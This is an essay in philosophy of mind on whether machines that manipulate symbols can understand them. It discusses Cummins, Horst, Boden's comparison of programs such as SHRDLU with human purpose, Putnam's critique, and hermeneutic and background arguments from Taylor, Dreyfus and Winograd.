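# Can a machine that manipulates representations understand them?

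## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers of mind and theorists of artificial intelligence ask whether a machine that manipulates representations can understand them. Computers store marks that stand for things, such as prices, faces or the positions of satellites, and transform those marks by rules. Some philosophers hold that a machine doing this in the right way would understand what the marks stand for. Others hold that marks mean something only to somebody, and that rules for rearranging marks don't provide that somebody. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, traces the idea behind the dispute to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning "is but reckoning", and observes that the idea caught on only three centuries later, once there were electronic computers.

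### A sum on an abacus

On a simple abacus with ten beads on each wire, the right-hand wire counts ones and the next wire counts tens. A shopkeeper has pushed seven beads across on the ones wire and wants to add five. She pushes three more, which fills the wire, then sends all ten back and moves one bead across on the tens wire. Finally, she pushes the remaining two across on the ones wire. The abacus now shows one ten and two ones, which is twelve. The routine works every time, and a child could learn it by heart without knowing that the beads had anything to do with numbers. A pocket calculator's circuits carry out a routine of the same general kind without anyone moving beads.

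Hardly anyone thinks an abacus understands numbers, and few people think a calculator does. To understand them, a device might need a wider range of abilities, senses that connect it to countable things, feelings, or a conscious subject to whom numbers mean something.

Larry Hauser disputes the intuition about the calculator. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reproduces a 1991 debate in which he defends his own calculator, "Cal", with a syllogism: calculating is thinking; Cal calculates; so Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises but balk at the conclusion. Hauser then considers what Cal might lack: consciousness, a will of its own, states that are about something, and the unity of a mind with many connected abilities. He argues that consciousness and free will fail as tests because nobody can verify them in anyone else. He finds aboutness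 and unity more credible, but too unclear to count for much against Cal. William Rapaport replied that calculators do think, in a weak and unexciting sense. Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one kind of contentful state, not that Cal is a conscious self. But he does think Cal can mean two by the binary numeral 10, which is close to what most people want to deny.

### Marks and what they stand for

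Neither device ever touches a number. Numbers are abstract, and what a wire or a circuit can hold is a numeral, which is a mark that stands for a number. Computers are on this view "numeral crunchers", as Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Computational Reflections*, puts it. Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, works out what it then takes for a machine to add. Let g be the function that takes a sequence of key presses x to a display y, and let I be an interpretation, a mapping that takes key presses and displays to numbers. The machine adds if there is an I such that

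g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

If you read the key presses as two numbers and add them yourself, you get the same number as when you read the display. The machine's physics determines g, which is related to addition only through I.

Cummins's account already uses most of the vocabulary of the dispute, which needs some care.

A *representation* is a state or mark that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank, and if it sticks at half when the tank is empty, it misrepresents that level. A puddle may show that it has rained, but it doesn't represent the rain in this sense because it can't be wrong about it. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske to the effect that the capacity to get things wrong helps define the notion of representation that matters here.

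A *symbol system* is a device that transforms marks by rules that depend only on their shape, and whose marks can also be given a systematic meaning. "Shape" covers any pattern the device can respond to, including the position of a bead or a voltage. School algebra on paper works like this, since a pupil can cancel the same term on both sides of an equation just by looking at the marks. Haugeland compares algebra with peg solitaire, in which a player jumps one peg over another and removes the one jumped. The game is the same if the player uses marbles instead of pegs, or helicopters on a big enough board. He says algebra and solitaire are equally meaningless when considered purely as games. But algebra also has a standard reading on which its marks concern numbers.

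*Syntax* is the shapes of the symbols and the rules for combining them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. A clerk who knows no Hungarian can alphabetize Hungarian index cards using only syntax, but he would need semantics to file them by subject. The usefulness of computers depends on designing syntactic rules that respect what the symbols mean. If the starting formulas are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, then, in Haugeland's slogan, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". A shopkeeper using an abacus relies on this when she moves the beads by rule and gets the right sum.

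*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief that it will snow is about the weather. Despite the name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Smith stresses how odd this relation is, since a thought can be about something distant, future or nonexistent, and no physical barrier can block the relation. A program calculating the digits of π would still be calculating them inside a lead vault. Sentences in books are also about things, though many philosophers add that they get their meaning from writers and readers, while a belief has its own.

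### The computational theory of mind

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is the transformation of representations according to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* presents this as the literal claim that the mind is a computing system, whatever it is physically made of. The classical model is the machine Alan Turing described in 1936. It scans one memory location at a time and writes, erases or moves according to a table, based only on the symbol it is scanning and its current state. *Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey 1998) uses the example of addition, which can be done by applying rules to the decimal numerals that name the numbers. Jerry Fodor extended this model to thought in general. He held that to think that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence with parts for John, loving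 and Mary. Because these parts can be recombined, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the theory as a cluster of positions. Connectionists, for instance, replace inner sentences with patterns of activity across a network of simple units that learn from experience. Colombo also lists understanding among the capacities that critics think no computational account can explain.

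The word "symbol" is ambiguous. Turing's mathematics requires only that there be finitely many symbols and that the machine can write them in memory. Many philosophers use the word more strictly, for something that represents a subject matter. A machine can therefore manipulate symbols in Turing's sense that represent nothing, and a neural network can manipulate symbols in the stricter sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out. Calling a computer a symbol manipulator leaves open whether its symbols mean anything, and to whom.

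### What "interpretation" can mean

The word "interpretation" applies both to Cummins's I and to a critic's reading of *Hamlet*. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, argues that sentences such as "this mark means bread" are similarly ambiguous, and he uses a set of brief stories to distinguish their senses.

The weakest sense is *interpretability in principle*, which requires only that a mapping be possible. Horst imagines dark patterns on a sandstone cliff in the Grand Canyon that match no writing system, past or present. Some future culture might adopt a script in which the patterns spell out a message, and they are suitable for such a script whether or not anyone adopts it. Horst concludes that, in this sense, any object can signify anything. Haugeland gives an arithmetical example in which a machine prints the string "= 5 = 1 ÷". The string reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8 under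 one key to the code and 1 + 1 = 2 under another. There are over a trillion ways of permuting the fifteen signs he uses, and nothing in the signs themselves gives a reason to prefer one over the rest. The second key stands out because it turns all the machine's outputs into true equations, which few keys do.

An *assigned interpretation* is a mapping that somebody has supplied. Horst distinguishes meanings assigned by a community's conventions from those assigned by an author's intention, because the two may disagree. For example, a patient called Jones sees the shape P on an eyechart and reports the letter P, but his optometrist, who drew the chart for Greek patients, insists that it is a rho. The mark can count as a P by the conventions for Roman letters, but the optometrist meant a rho. A programmer who decides that a certain stretch of memory will hold a customer's age is also assigning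 an interpretation. Cummins considers a calculator whose keys carry the wrong labels. One could still work out which number each key stands for in the machine by looking for the mapping under which the machine adds. That mapping would exist even though nobody had assigned it.

An *actual reading* is an event in which a user takes a mark to mean something. The shopkeeper glances at her beads and reads twelve. In Horst's detective story, a poisoned lawyer leaves a note with the single word PAIN. Inspector Lestrade reads it as the English word, but Sherlock Holmes, having learned that the victim's French housekeeper was also his heir, reads it as the French for bread. Both would be actual readings even if the lawyer had been scribbling letters at random.

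*Interpretation by a subject* is the act of making sense of something, by someone for whom it has meaning. Horst's list, which concerns how marks get their types and meanings, does not include it as a separate item, but his story contains an example. Besides choosing a dictionary meaning for "bread", Holmes asks why a dying man would write the word, and connects it to the housekeeper's baking, the inheritance and the poison. This kind of interpretation does not require marks, since people also make sense of a friend's silence. Hermeneutic theories take it to be how we grasp human thought and action generally.

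It is easy to slide from one of these to another. Haugeland himself says that to interpret a system is tantamount to "making sense of" it, and by this he means finding meanings for its outputs on which they hang together as, say, arithmetic or conversation. That is a demand on the outputs, and the people who study the machine judge whether it succeeds. A calculator's display can make perfectly good sense in that way without anything making sense *to the calculator*. (Programmers have yet another use of the word, for software that carries out a program written in a language such as Python. Smith keeps that use apart from the question of what symbols refer to.)

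### Understanding and its neighbours

"Understanding" has no agreed definition either. In ordinary use, someone who understands addition grasps what a sum means, and we expect her to be able to explain it, notice absurd answers, and apply it in new situations. In people, three other things tend to accompany understanding, so it is tempting to treat any of them as a substitute for it.

Correct performance is the easiest to observe. The abacus routine produces it without obvious understanding, while an accountant who misadds a restaurant bill understands addition but gets the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a machine could pass Turing's test, by conversing so that judges could not tell it from a person, and still come nowhere near genuine thought. Haugeland calls the general form of this objection the "hollow shell" strategy, which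 holds that however well a system acts as if it understands, it does not, because it lacks some further ingredient X. He compares it to saying that nothing brewed from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like. Saying that coal tar will never taste like wine is instead like predicting that machines will never perform as if they understood. Better machines could refute that prediction, but not the hollow-shell objection.

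Having meaningful states is also different from understanding. A railway timetable represents departures, sometimes wrongly, but nobody thinks it understands trains. The timetable may be too easy a case, because people write and read it. The fuel gauge is a little harder, since its needle moves with the fuel whether or not anyone looks. Even if the needle's position is about the fuel, concluding that the gauge understands something about fuel requires a further argument.

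Consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a given creature, can also exist without understanding. A traveller who hears two strangers talking in a language she does not know is fully conscious of the sounds but understands none of them. Whether understanding can exist without consciousness is much less clear. A sleeping accountant still understands bookkeeping, in the sense that she has the ability when she wakes, but she is conscious at other times, so her case does not settle whether something that was never conscious could understand. Many people think it plainly could not. Hauser replies that in practice we do not consult consciousness when we decide that other people think, because we cannot observe theirs.

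### The two claims

The *sufficiency claim* is that running the right computation over representations is enough for understanding. The *interpretation requirement* is that understanding also needs a subject who interprets the representations.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, rejects the sufficiency claim, arguing that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough for it. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, comes close to the interpretation requirement when he writes that symbols must have relevance for the entity that manipulates them if they are to be information at all. These positions differ, because someone could reject the sufficiency claim on the ground that computation lacks, for example, a body or the right causal contact with the world, and have no view about interpreting subjects.

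A middle position accepts the interpretation requirement and holds that a machine can meet it. Rapaport defends such a view in a reply to the philosopher James Fetzer, arguing that if a semiotic system is one that interprets signs, then people and computers both qualify. People who hold the middle position can disagree about what the machine would need. If the right computation is enough to produce an interpreting subject, then the sufficiency claim is also true, and the two claims are compatible. If the machine also needs sensors, a history of learning, or something at stake in what it does, then the sufficiency claim is false, but a machine might still understand.

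## Boden's comparison of human subjectivity with what computers do

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued from the 1970s onwards that computers can help explain how a physical thing could have a mind. Many people worried that any science which treated human beings as machines would have to leave out their purposes and point of view. Boden thought this depended on the kind of machine. Some computer programs act on a representation of their situation, and it is hard to explain what they do without mentioning what they represent. In this respect they are more like people than like clocks. But in *Minds and Mechanisms*, her 1981 essay collection, she denied that computers literally have mental states that are about anything.

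### Purpose in a physical world

In *Intentionality and physical systems*, Boden (1970) rejects the view that a purely physical system cannot have intentionality. Philosophers who hold this view deny that psychological language reduces to the language of physiology, and add that no underlying causal account could adequately explain behaviour for which a psychological explanation is appropriate. Boden agrees that the two kinds of description are distinct and that neither translates into the other, but denies that this rules out a causal account. A physicist could trace every movement of a chess player's arm without using the word "check", and it would still be true that the player moved her king because it was in check.

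Boden (1972), in *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*, addressed an old puzzle about how a purpose can cause behaviour. When a man walks to the shop to buy bread, the purchase is still in the future, and it will never happen if the shop is shut, so it is hard to see how it could cause him to walk there. Colby (1973), in *Book Review*, welcomed Boden's solution, which takes computer models as the key analogy. On this account, behaviour is directed by a concept or model of the goal that the system already has. Colby, who had himself worked on a computer simulation of paranoia, also agreed with Boden that explanations by purpose and by mechanism complement each other, and that replacing purpose with mechanism loses explanatory power.

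Gray (1983), in *Minds and mechanisms*, quotes the jacket of Boden's 1981 collection, which credits the "computational metaphor" with stressing purpose and subjectivity, features that many psychological theories had ignored or even denied. The book has a chapter on behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to do without inner mental states. The computer was useful against behaviourism because it is hard to explain even a chess program, let alone a human player, without referring to inner representations.

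Boden relies on an intentional theory of action, which explains what an agent does by the content of the agent's beliefs and desires. Readers have to do some reconstruction to find a hermeneutic theory in her work as well. She shares the hermeneutic interest in how a situation looks to the person in it, but disagrees with anyone who concludes that causal science cannot deal with such things.

### The argument for the analogy

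Pieced together from these texts, her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What people do depends on how they represent their situation and their goals, and these representations may not match the facts.
2. An explanation of a human action therefore has to mention what the agent's representations are about.
3. Some computer programs also do what they do because of what their stored symbols represent, and a description of the circuitry would leave this out.
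4. These programs run on physical machines, in which nothing happens except through physical causes.
5. So explanation by content is compatible with physical causation, and programs can serve as models of how representations guide action.

The claim about circuitry needs the most defence. According to Colby, Boden accused Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher critical of artificial intelligence, of confusing a symbolic code with the information it encodes. Two airlines may store the days of the week in completely different codes, on different makes of computer. If both systems reject a booking because the Tuesday flight is full, the explanation is the same, although the electrical events have little in common.

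The conclusion is about explanation and does not imply that the programs believe or want anything. Boden's critics found it unclear how much more she wanted to claim.

### SHRDLU and the blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. A user typed instructions and questions in English, and the program moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table with a robot hand. The table, blocks and hand were simulated and drawn on a screen. Winograd's 1972 book contains a sample dialogue of 44 items. Boden (1977) quotes an excerpt from it in the lecture *Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe*.

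Suppose a green pyramid sits on a red cube, and the user tells SHRDLU to put the cube on a blue block. The hand can only grasp the cube if its top is clear, so the program adopts the subgoal of clearing it. It finds a free spot on the table, moves the pyramid there, then picks up the cube and puts it on the block. As it works, it stores which action served which goal. If the user asks why it moved the pyramid, the program looks up the goal the move served and answers that it was to clear the cube. If she asks why it did that, the program goes up one level and answers that it was to put the cube on the blue block. If she asks why again, it answers that she told it to.

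An engineer could describe the same few seconds completely in terms of voltages. From that description alone, it would be very hard to see that the program would have left the pyramid alone if the pyramid had been on the table, or that it would have cleared away a small block in the same way. Explaining the program's actions by its goals makes both obvious. It also deals with the puzzle about the bread. When the hand lifted the pyramid, the cube was not yet on the block, but the program already had a description of it there in memory, and that was enough to guide the search for a plan.

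SHRDLU also had to resolve ambiguous instructions. In "put it in the box", for example, "it" could refer to several things, and the program chose among them using grammar, the conversation so far and the layout of the table. Sherlock Holmes did something similar with the lawyer's note, but he also looked for the motive behind it. SHRDLU could not reason about why a user would want a block in a box.

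SHRDLU is a weaker example of representation than it looks. When someone carries an umbrella on a dry day, we explain it by her false belief that it will rain. SHRDLU could make few such mistakes about its blocks, because the record it consulted also determined, for practical purposes, where the simulated blocks were. A fuel gauge whose reading could never be wrong would hardly count as representing the fuel. Gerald Sussman's program, which Boden also cites in the lecture, is a better example. It wrote plans for stacking blocks, tried them out, and looked for the fault when a plan failed, so the result it planned for could differ from what happened.

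A sceptic can also compare SHRDLU to the abacus, since its rules respond to the shapes of the stored symbols and Winograd decided that a certain string would stand for a red cube. On this view, explaining the program by its goals is useful to us because we know his interpretation, but it tells us nothing about what the symbols mean to the program. Boden's argument survives this objection as long as she claims only that such explanations are indispensable and consistent with physics. She would need a further argument to support a claim about the program's own point of view.

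### Whose interests the program serves

The questions to SHRDLU end when the program answers that it acted because the user told it to. Boden has terms for this in a note to the 1977 lecture, where she mentions "intrinsic interests" and the associated "stopping-points" in purposive explanation, and refers the reader to her 1972 book. The longest passage she cites from that book begins with the chapter on instincts and natural goals.

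These terms suggest how Boden drew the limit of the analogy, though the details here are a reconstruction. The man is walking to the shop because he wants bread, and he wants bread because he is hungry. The explanation ends with this interest of his own, since it makes no sense to ask what he hopes to achieve by being hungry. Explaining why SHRDLU cleared the cube leads instead to other people's interests. The user wanted the cube on the block, perhaps to test the program, and Winograd wanted a program that would pass such tests. The arrangement of the blocks doesn't matter to SHRDLU, so it "wanted" to clear the cube only in a manner of speaking.

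SHRDLU has nothing at stake. If it did, it would not matter where the stake came from, because our own interests come from outside too. Evolution gave us hunger, and parents and employers supply many of our other aims. But the man does not eat for the sake of evolution, and an employee who does as she is told has her own reasons for obeying, such as her salary.

Boden wanted programmers to try modelling interests. Colby reports that she recommended William McDougall's theory of mind as a rich one to simulate. McDougall was an early twentieth-century psychologist who stressed instinct. Colby thought his theory seemed too holistic for model builders, who simplify and take one part at a time, but he conceded that they might need most of the parts at once to model the mind. Boden's question about interests would still apply to a full simulation, because a hunger that a psychologist simulates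 in order to study hunger serves the psychologist's interests.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who reviewed *Minds and Mechanisms* in 1982, attributes a stronger denial to Boden in *Machines with a Point of View*: that computers could not, even in principle, be conscious or have intentional states except in a metaphorical sense. The argument from interests gives good reason to deny that SHRDLU has such states, but it doesn't obviously apply to every possible computer. Boden also couldn't easily appeal to what computers are made of, because in her answer to Searle, as the teaching notes *Boden's Reply* summarise it, she questions his claim that intentionality necessarily comes from biochemical processes. To rule out every computer, she would need a further premise, perhaps that an artefact's goals always remain its maker's goals. That is hard to defend if the makers neither chose nor foresaw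 the machine's goals.

### Putnam's charge of inconsistency

Putnam complains that Boden makes strong claims and surrounds them with disclaimers. In what he calls her disclaimer mode, she warns against the intellectual imperialism of some AI researchers, urges people to try to falsify strong claims, and denies computers literal intentional states. In her "selling mode", she announces that we now have "machines with a point of view of their own". Such machines, she writes, have a subjective model of the world and of their own actions in it, which they use to deliberate about what they should do and should not have done. She thinks these machines help us to understand how subjectivity, purpose and freedom can characterise parts of the material world.

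The passage probably comes from *Human Values in a Mechanistic Universe*, a lecture which the 1981 collection reprints, and the lecture's opening suggests a milder reading. Boden begins with the Roman Catholic Church's opposition to cremation. She says cremation is theologically permissible, but the image of a body turning to ashes within minutes seems to contradict the resurrection even more powerfully than burial does. The image of people as machines might similarly damage belief in freedom and purpose, even where there is no real contradiction. In the passage Putnam quotes, her remedy is a "richer image of machines", which can work without being literally true.

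Daniel Dennett's definition of an intentional system helps to state the milder reading exactly. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) applies the term to anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. SHRDLU is an intentional system because we can predict its next move by supposing that it wants to clear the cube. Boden can consistently say that such explanations work for both people and some programs, while denying that the programs have beliefs and desires in the sense that people do.

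The words "of their own" are harder to explain away, because they describe the machines. In a modest sense, a program has a point of view of its own if it acts on a model that can differ both from the facts and from what its programmer believes. Sussman's program arguably had one. In a more ambitious sense, only something to which things matter has a point of view, and Boden's limit excludes computers from having one. Her two modes contradict each other if she meant the ambitious sense, but not if she meant the modest one.

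On the modest reading, however, the analogy with computers achieves only part of what Boden wanted. She wanted it to counteract the dehumanising effects of mechanism by showing how human values could exist in a mechanistic universe. Programs can show how a representation of a goal might guide a physical system, but not how a physical system comes to have interests that make some goals worth pursuing, because on her account programs have no such interests. To explain how humans come to have them, which is arguably the more worrying half of the problem, she has to rely on what she says about instincts and natural goals.

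Boden remained both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. Boden (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI can lead to respect for the power and complexity of the human mind, but warns that members of the public may credit sensible-looking programs with much more inferential power than they have. Putnam's complaint about her tone still seems fair, since someone who read only her sentence about points of view would not guess that she had such reservations.

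### What the metaphor is for

In 1983, Boden extended the comparison to animals in a paper on artificial intelligence and animal psychology. Colin Beer, of Rutgers University's Institute of Animal Behavior, responded in the same volume of the journal with *Minds and machines: Motive for metaphor?* (Beer, 1983). His references span a long dispute, from Descartes and T. H. Huxley's essay on whether animals are automata to Dennett and Searle.

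Describing an animal as computing something can be useful even if the description is only a metaphor, and whether or not the animal has a point of view. For example, biologists have described hoverflies as computing the courses they set to intercept moving targets. This might be literally correct, if the fly's brain stores an estimate of the target's speed and derives a heading from it, or it might just mean that the fly's turns follow a formula. Either way, the description suggests an experiment, because a fly that relies on a fixed assumption about the size of its target should set off in the wrong direction after something larger.

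Success of this kind supports only describing minds in terms taken from computers, which Boden called "the computational metaphor in psychology" in the title of one essay. No discovery about hoverflies would justify the reverse, such as saying that a machine has a point of view.

### Defining computation by meaning

In Boden's later work, the question of what machines have came to depend partly on what computation is. Boden and Mellor (1984) discuss her definition of computation, in the broadest sense, as drawing inferences from representations in *What Is Computational Psychology?*. A device that computes in this sense must already have representations.

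In *Mind as Machine* (2006), her two-volume history of cognitive science, Boden looks for a notion of computation that would cover the whole field. Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'*, objects that the only precise notion is digital computation as Turing defined it. Boden admits that Turing's notion leaves out cybernetics and even connectionist networks, but she takes this as a reason to widen it, since restricting computation to what Turing described would be like restricting physics to the mathematics available to Galileo. One of her suggestions is to count whatever methods computer modellers actually use, which Müller says sounds circular. Another is "to present computation as intentional, and meaning as computational". Müller comments only that Boden herself admits this suggestion is the least clear.

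Müller argues against wide notions of computing in general. If computing means any kind of information processing, we are close to saying that everything is a computer, and the claim that the mind is one becomes trivial. If computing means digital computation, the claim is substantial, but many people reject it and Müller thinks it is false.

The intentional proposal can probably avoid the charge of triviality. A river changes in regular ways without drawing inferences from representations, so it would not count as computing. But the proposal has a problem that Müller does not raise. If we have to establish that a system's states have meaning before we can say that it computes, we can't use the fact that it computes to explain how they got that meaning. Someone who doubts that SHRDLU's symbols mean anything to SHRDLU will also doubt that it computes, and the definition doesn't help us decide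 who is right. The proposal also fits badly with Boden's earlier denial. If computation is literally intentional and ordinary computers literally compute, they have intentional states in more than a metaphorical sense. Boden may have changed her mind in the intervening 25 years.

### Interpretation as something a process does

Nordenstam (1989), in *Book Reviews*, quotes Boden's 1988 book *Computer Models of Mind*, which defines psychology as the study of the computational processes by which mental representations are "constructed, organized, interpreted, and transformed". In this definition, computational processes interpret representations, and there is no mention of a separate subject who reads the results. If human interpretation consisted only of such processes, some computation would be enough for it, though perhaps none that SHRDLU carried out. Boden also writes that a psychological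 science, if one is possible, must be expressible in computational terms. That claim is weaker, because meteorologists express theories of storms in computational terms without supposing that storms compute.

Tore Nordenstam, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, tests the programme on one of Boden's examples, the remark "Just off to buy Ruskin's birthday card". Boden asks whether a hearer works out the grammar before the meanings of the words or does both together, and what the hearer understands about the speaker. Nordenstam replies that the analysis a program can perform falls far short of everyday understanding. He argues that a hearer has to be familiar with practices such as celebrating birthdays, and with their place in a whole form of life, to understand the remark.

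A programmer could respond by adding facts about birthdays, for example that they come once a year and that people may feel hurt if a friend forgets. Nordenstam's objection is serious only if familiarity with a practice takes more than having such facts. Familiarity might require having taken part in the practice, or having cared whether a birthday card arrived.

Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, came to think that the critics of AI had a better case than its enthusiasts. In *Thinking machines*, an essay he wrote after his work on the program, he traces the trouble to the "patchwork rationalism" that had guided AI research, not to silicon circuits or Boolean logic. He compares the kind of intelligence that AI can produce on this basis to bureaucracy, and proposes a different approach to design, which he calls hermeneutic constructivism.

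## Interpretation as making sense of things that matter to someone

Winograd took the word "hermeneutic" from a tradition that began with the reading of scripture and law. A judge who applies an old statute has to work out what its words mean for a case its drafters never imagined. In the nineteenth century, the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey extended interpretation from texts to human life. He held that we explain nature but understand mental life. A geologist explains a landslide by showing how it follows from the slope, the rainfall and general laws. A historian can look for the causes of a general's retreat in the same way, but she hasn't understood it until she sees how the situation looked to him and why retreating made sense. Dilthey thought historians could do this because they have lives of their own, with hopes and fears like those of the people they study.

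In *Truth and Method* (1960), Hans-Georg Gadamer stressed how much interpreters rely on expectations they bring to a text. Readers expect to find certain kinds of things in a letter or a play, and they have picked up these expectations from their own time and tradition. Gadamer called them prejudices, meaning judgements made before the evidence is examined, which may turn out right or wrong. A reader without any could not begin to interpret a text, but a good reader gives up those that don't fit it.

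### "Is the patient eating?"

Winograd's essay on thinking machines, reprinted in *Mind <> Computer*, a 1995 special issue of Informatica, illustrates this with a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor is about to examine the patient, he wants to know whether she is having a meal right now. If she is in hospital for anorexia, he wants to know whether she has eaten a reasonable amount in the past day. If she has just had surgery, he may be asking whether she has taken any food by mouth. A nurse normally answers the question the doctor meant without noticing the other possible meanings.

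Suppose the patient had an operation yesterday, and the nurse replies, "Only soup so far." The doctor looks at his watch and says he'll come back in ten minutes. That response doesn't fit a question about diet, and the nurse realises that he had come to examine the patient and was asking whether she was in the middle of lunch. The nurse's idea of the visit had shaped how she interpreted the question, and reinterpreting the question led her to correct that idea.

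This is the hermeneutic circle, in which we understand the parts of something through the whole, and the whole only through its parts. An interpreter can still make progress by starting with a rough guess and improving it, but she never reaches evidence that needs no interpreting. Charles Taylor's *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* points out that when someone rejects her reading, she can only offer further readings, and in the end has to rely on an understanding that they share. If a colleague insists that the doctor was asking about soup, for example, the nurse can only point to the glance at the watch and the promise to return, which her colleague has to interpret too.

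Taylor says that many philosophers found this intolerable and tried to avoid it. Empiricists tried to build knowledge from "brute data", which nobody could question by offering a rival interpretation. He regards computer-influenced theories of intelligence as a more rigorous version of the same project. If a theorist can turn an account of thinking into a program, and a machine can run it on input it can recognise by itself, then the account doesn't rely on anyone's intuition to fill its gaps.

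### Meaning for a subject

Taylor calls the meaning a situation can have for the person in it "experiential meaning". Rock formations and snow crystals have patterns, but these don't mean anything to the rock or the snow, and unless we have a subject in mind, it is arbitrary which patterns we pick out. Experiential meaning is the meaning of something for a subject, and it exists only in a field of other meanings. For example, an employee's manner towards her boss might be respectful, cringing, ironic or insolent. Each of these is what it is partly by contrast with the others, and none would be possible in a society without hierarchy. Words have meaning in a field too, but they also refer to things in the world.

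The same circle appears when we explain emotions. To explain shame, we have to mention shameful situations and the wish to hide. But a shameful situation is one that warrants shame, and hiding out of shame is different from hiding from a gunman, so both parts of the explanation depend on the concept of shame. Someone who had none of these concepts could not learn them from definitions. Taylor thinks she would have to be "in on a certain experience", which people acquire by growing up among others who blame, admire and respect one another.

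People also interpret themselves. A man who blames his low spirits on overwork may come to see that he is ashamed of his job. On Taylor's account, accepting the new description changes what he feels and does, so he has not simply found a feeling that was there all along. He has not made the feeling up either, since he could have been wrong. In *Self-interpreting animals*, Taylor treats self-interpretation as a theme that runs through Dilthey and as one of the basic ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A later article, *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, adds that for Taylor emotions involve "strong evaluation", which means judging what is worthy rather than noticing what one happens to want.

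### The argument from the background

Critics of AI turned this account of understanding into an argument against machines.

1. To understand what people say and do, one has to read it against a background of human concerns and practices.
2. Nobody can fully write this background down as representations, such as facts and rules.
3. A device that only manipulates representations has no background beyond what somebody could write down in this form.
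4. So a device that only manipulates representations does not understand what people say and do.

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic whom Boden accused of confusing codes with information, took the argument largely from Heidegger. A carpenter using a hammer exercises a skill rather than consulting a list of facts about hammers. The hammer makes sense to her along with nails, customers and the job of being a carpenter. The Dreyfus brothers therefore distinguish a universe, which is a set of interrelated facts, from a world, which is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. The blocks that SHRDLU moved around belonged to a tiny universe. Researchers hoped to build up to everyday life by joining many such domains together, but the brothers think this could never have worked. Business and the theatre are elaborations of the everyday world rather than self-contained pieces that add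 up to it, and they make sense only to people who already live in it.

AI researchers tried to supply the background directly. In 1973, Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed the "frame", a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots with default values, so a program could assume there would be a cake unless its input indicated otherwise. The Dreyfus brothers note that Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, had tried something similar decades earlier. He set out to list everything we expect of ordinary objects, found that he had to include more and more of our everyday understanding, and concluded at seventy-five that the task was infinite. Heidegger thought the background consists of skills and practices rather than beliefs, so it has no content to write down. A child who has played with water and sand for years knows how they behave, but she may have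 learned what to do in many typical cases without any theory of liquids.

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, had earlier given the body a central role. Someone who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither at first. Since she is at a meal, she soon guesses that it is milk, and only then can she tell whether it is fresh or sour. Her sense of the whole comes first and shapes how she perceives the details. A computer, Dreyfus thought, has to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all, so it could only test hypotheses against fixed data. He concluded that only a being with a body can recognise things as humans do.

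Winograd reached similar conclusions from an engineering perspective. A medical program might have a rule that begins "IF Eating(x)". The rule works reliably only if everyone who writes or reads the rules means the same thing by "Eating". A programmer could replace the word with two terms, "Currently-Dining" and "Taking-Solids", and add a rule that picks the first in a context of immediate action. But recognising such a context takes interpretation, for example to decide whether it includes a doctor who plans to examine the patient after lunch. Winograd sees an infinite regress, because each new rule relies on something the system doesn't represent. Problems arise in the cases the programmer didn't foresee. He also quotes Anatol Holt's remark that a brilliant chess move shows no intelligence if the room is filling with smoke.

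### How well the premises hold up

The claim that understanding needs a background of concerns is convincing for the nurse's conversation, but much less so for arithmetic. Winograd grants that programs do well at board games and technical analysis, which demand little common sense. The Dreyfus brothers would reply that even physics makes sense only against common human concerns. Those concerns may explain why anyone does physics, but that doesn't show that one needs them to follow a derivation. The argument therefore applies mainly to understanding people.

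An interpreter also doesn't need to share the particular concerns she interprets. A historian can understand duels without wanting to fight one. Taylor allows that people can enter a foreign way of life "if only in imagination". But the historian can draw on her own sense of honour or humiliation, and a machine might have nothing comparable.

Much of the evidence that nobody can write the background down comes from failed attempts. Winograd mentions CADUCEUS, a medical diagnosis program with 6,500 rules about symptoms. After fifteen years of development, it reportedly got only 75% of its carefully selected test cases right. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer writing in the same issue of Informatica, adds two larger projects that missed their goals. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed for human-level intelligence by the end of the 1980s, and the American CYC project tried to build a vast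 store of common sense, largely by hand.

Failures like these can't show that success is impossible. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, replied more specifically in a note, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986). He admitted that some of the examples from Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores were hard for existing methods. But he thought they called for better ones, such as non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new, and perhaps a formal treatment of contexts. Four decades later, programs built on hand-written rules still haven't captured common sense in general, so Dreyfus and Winograd seem to have been right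 about that approach.

Dreyfus drew some wrong conclusions. In 1972, he considered a machine that would type whatever anyone said to it, and judged further progress unlikely because listeners use the meaning of the whole sentence to identify its sounds. He was right about listeners, but phones now take dictation. Software can use the surrounding words to identify an unclear sound without having a body.

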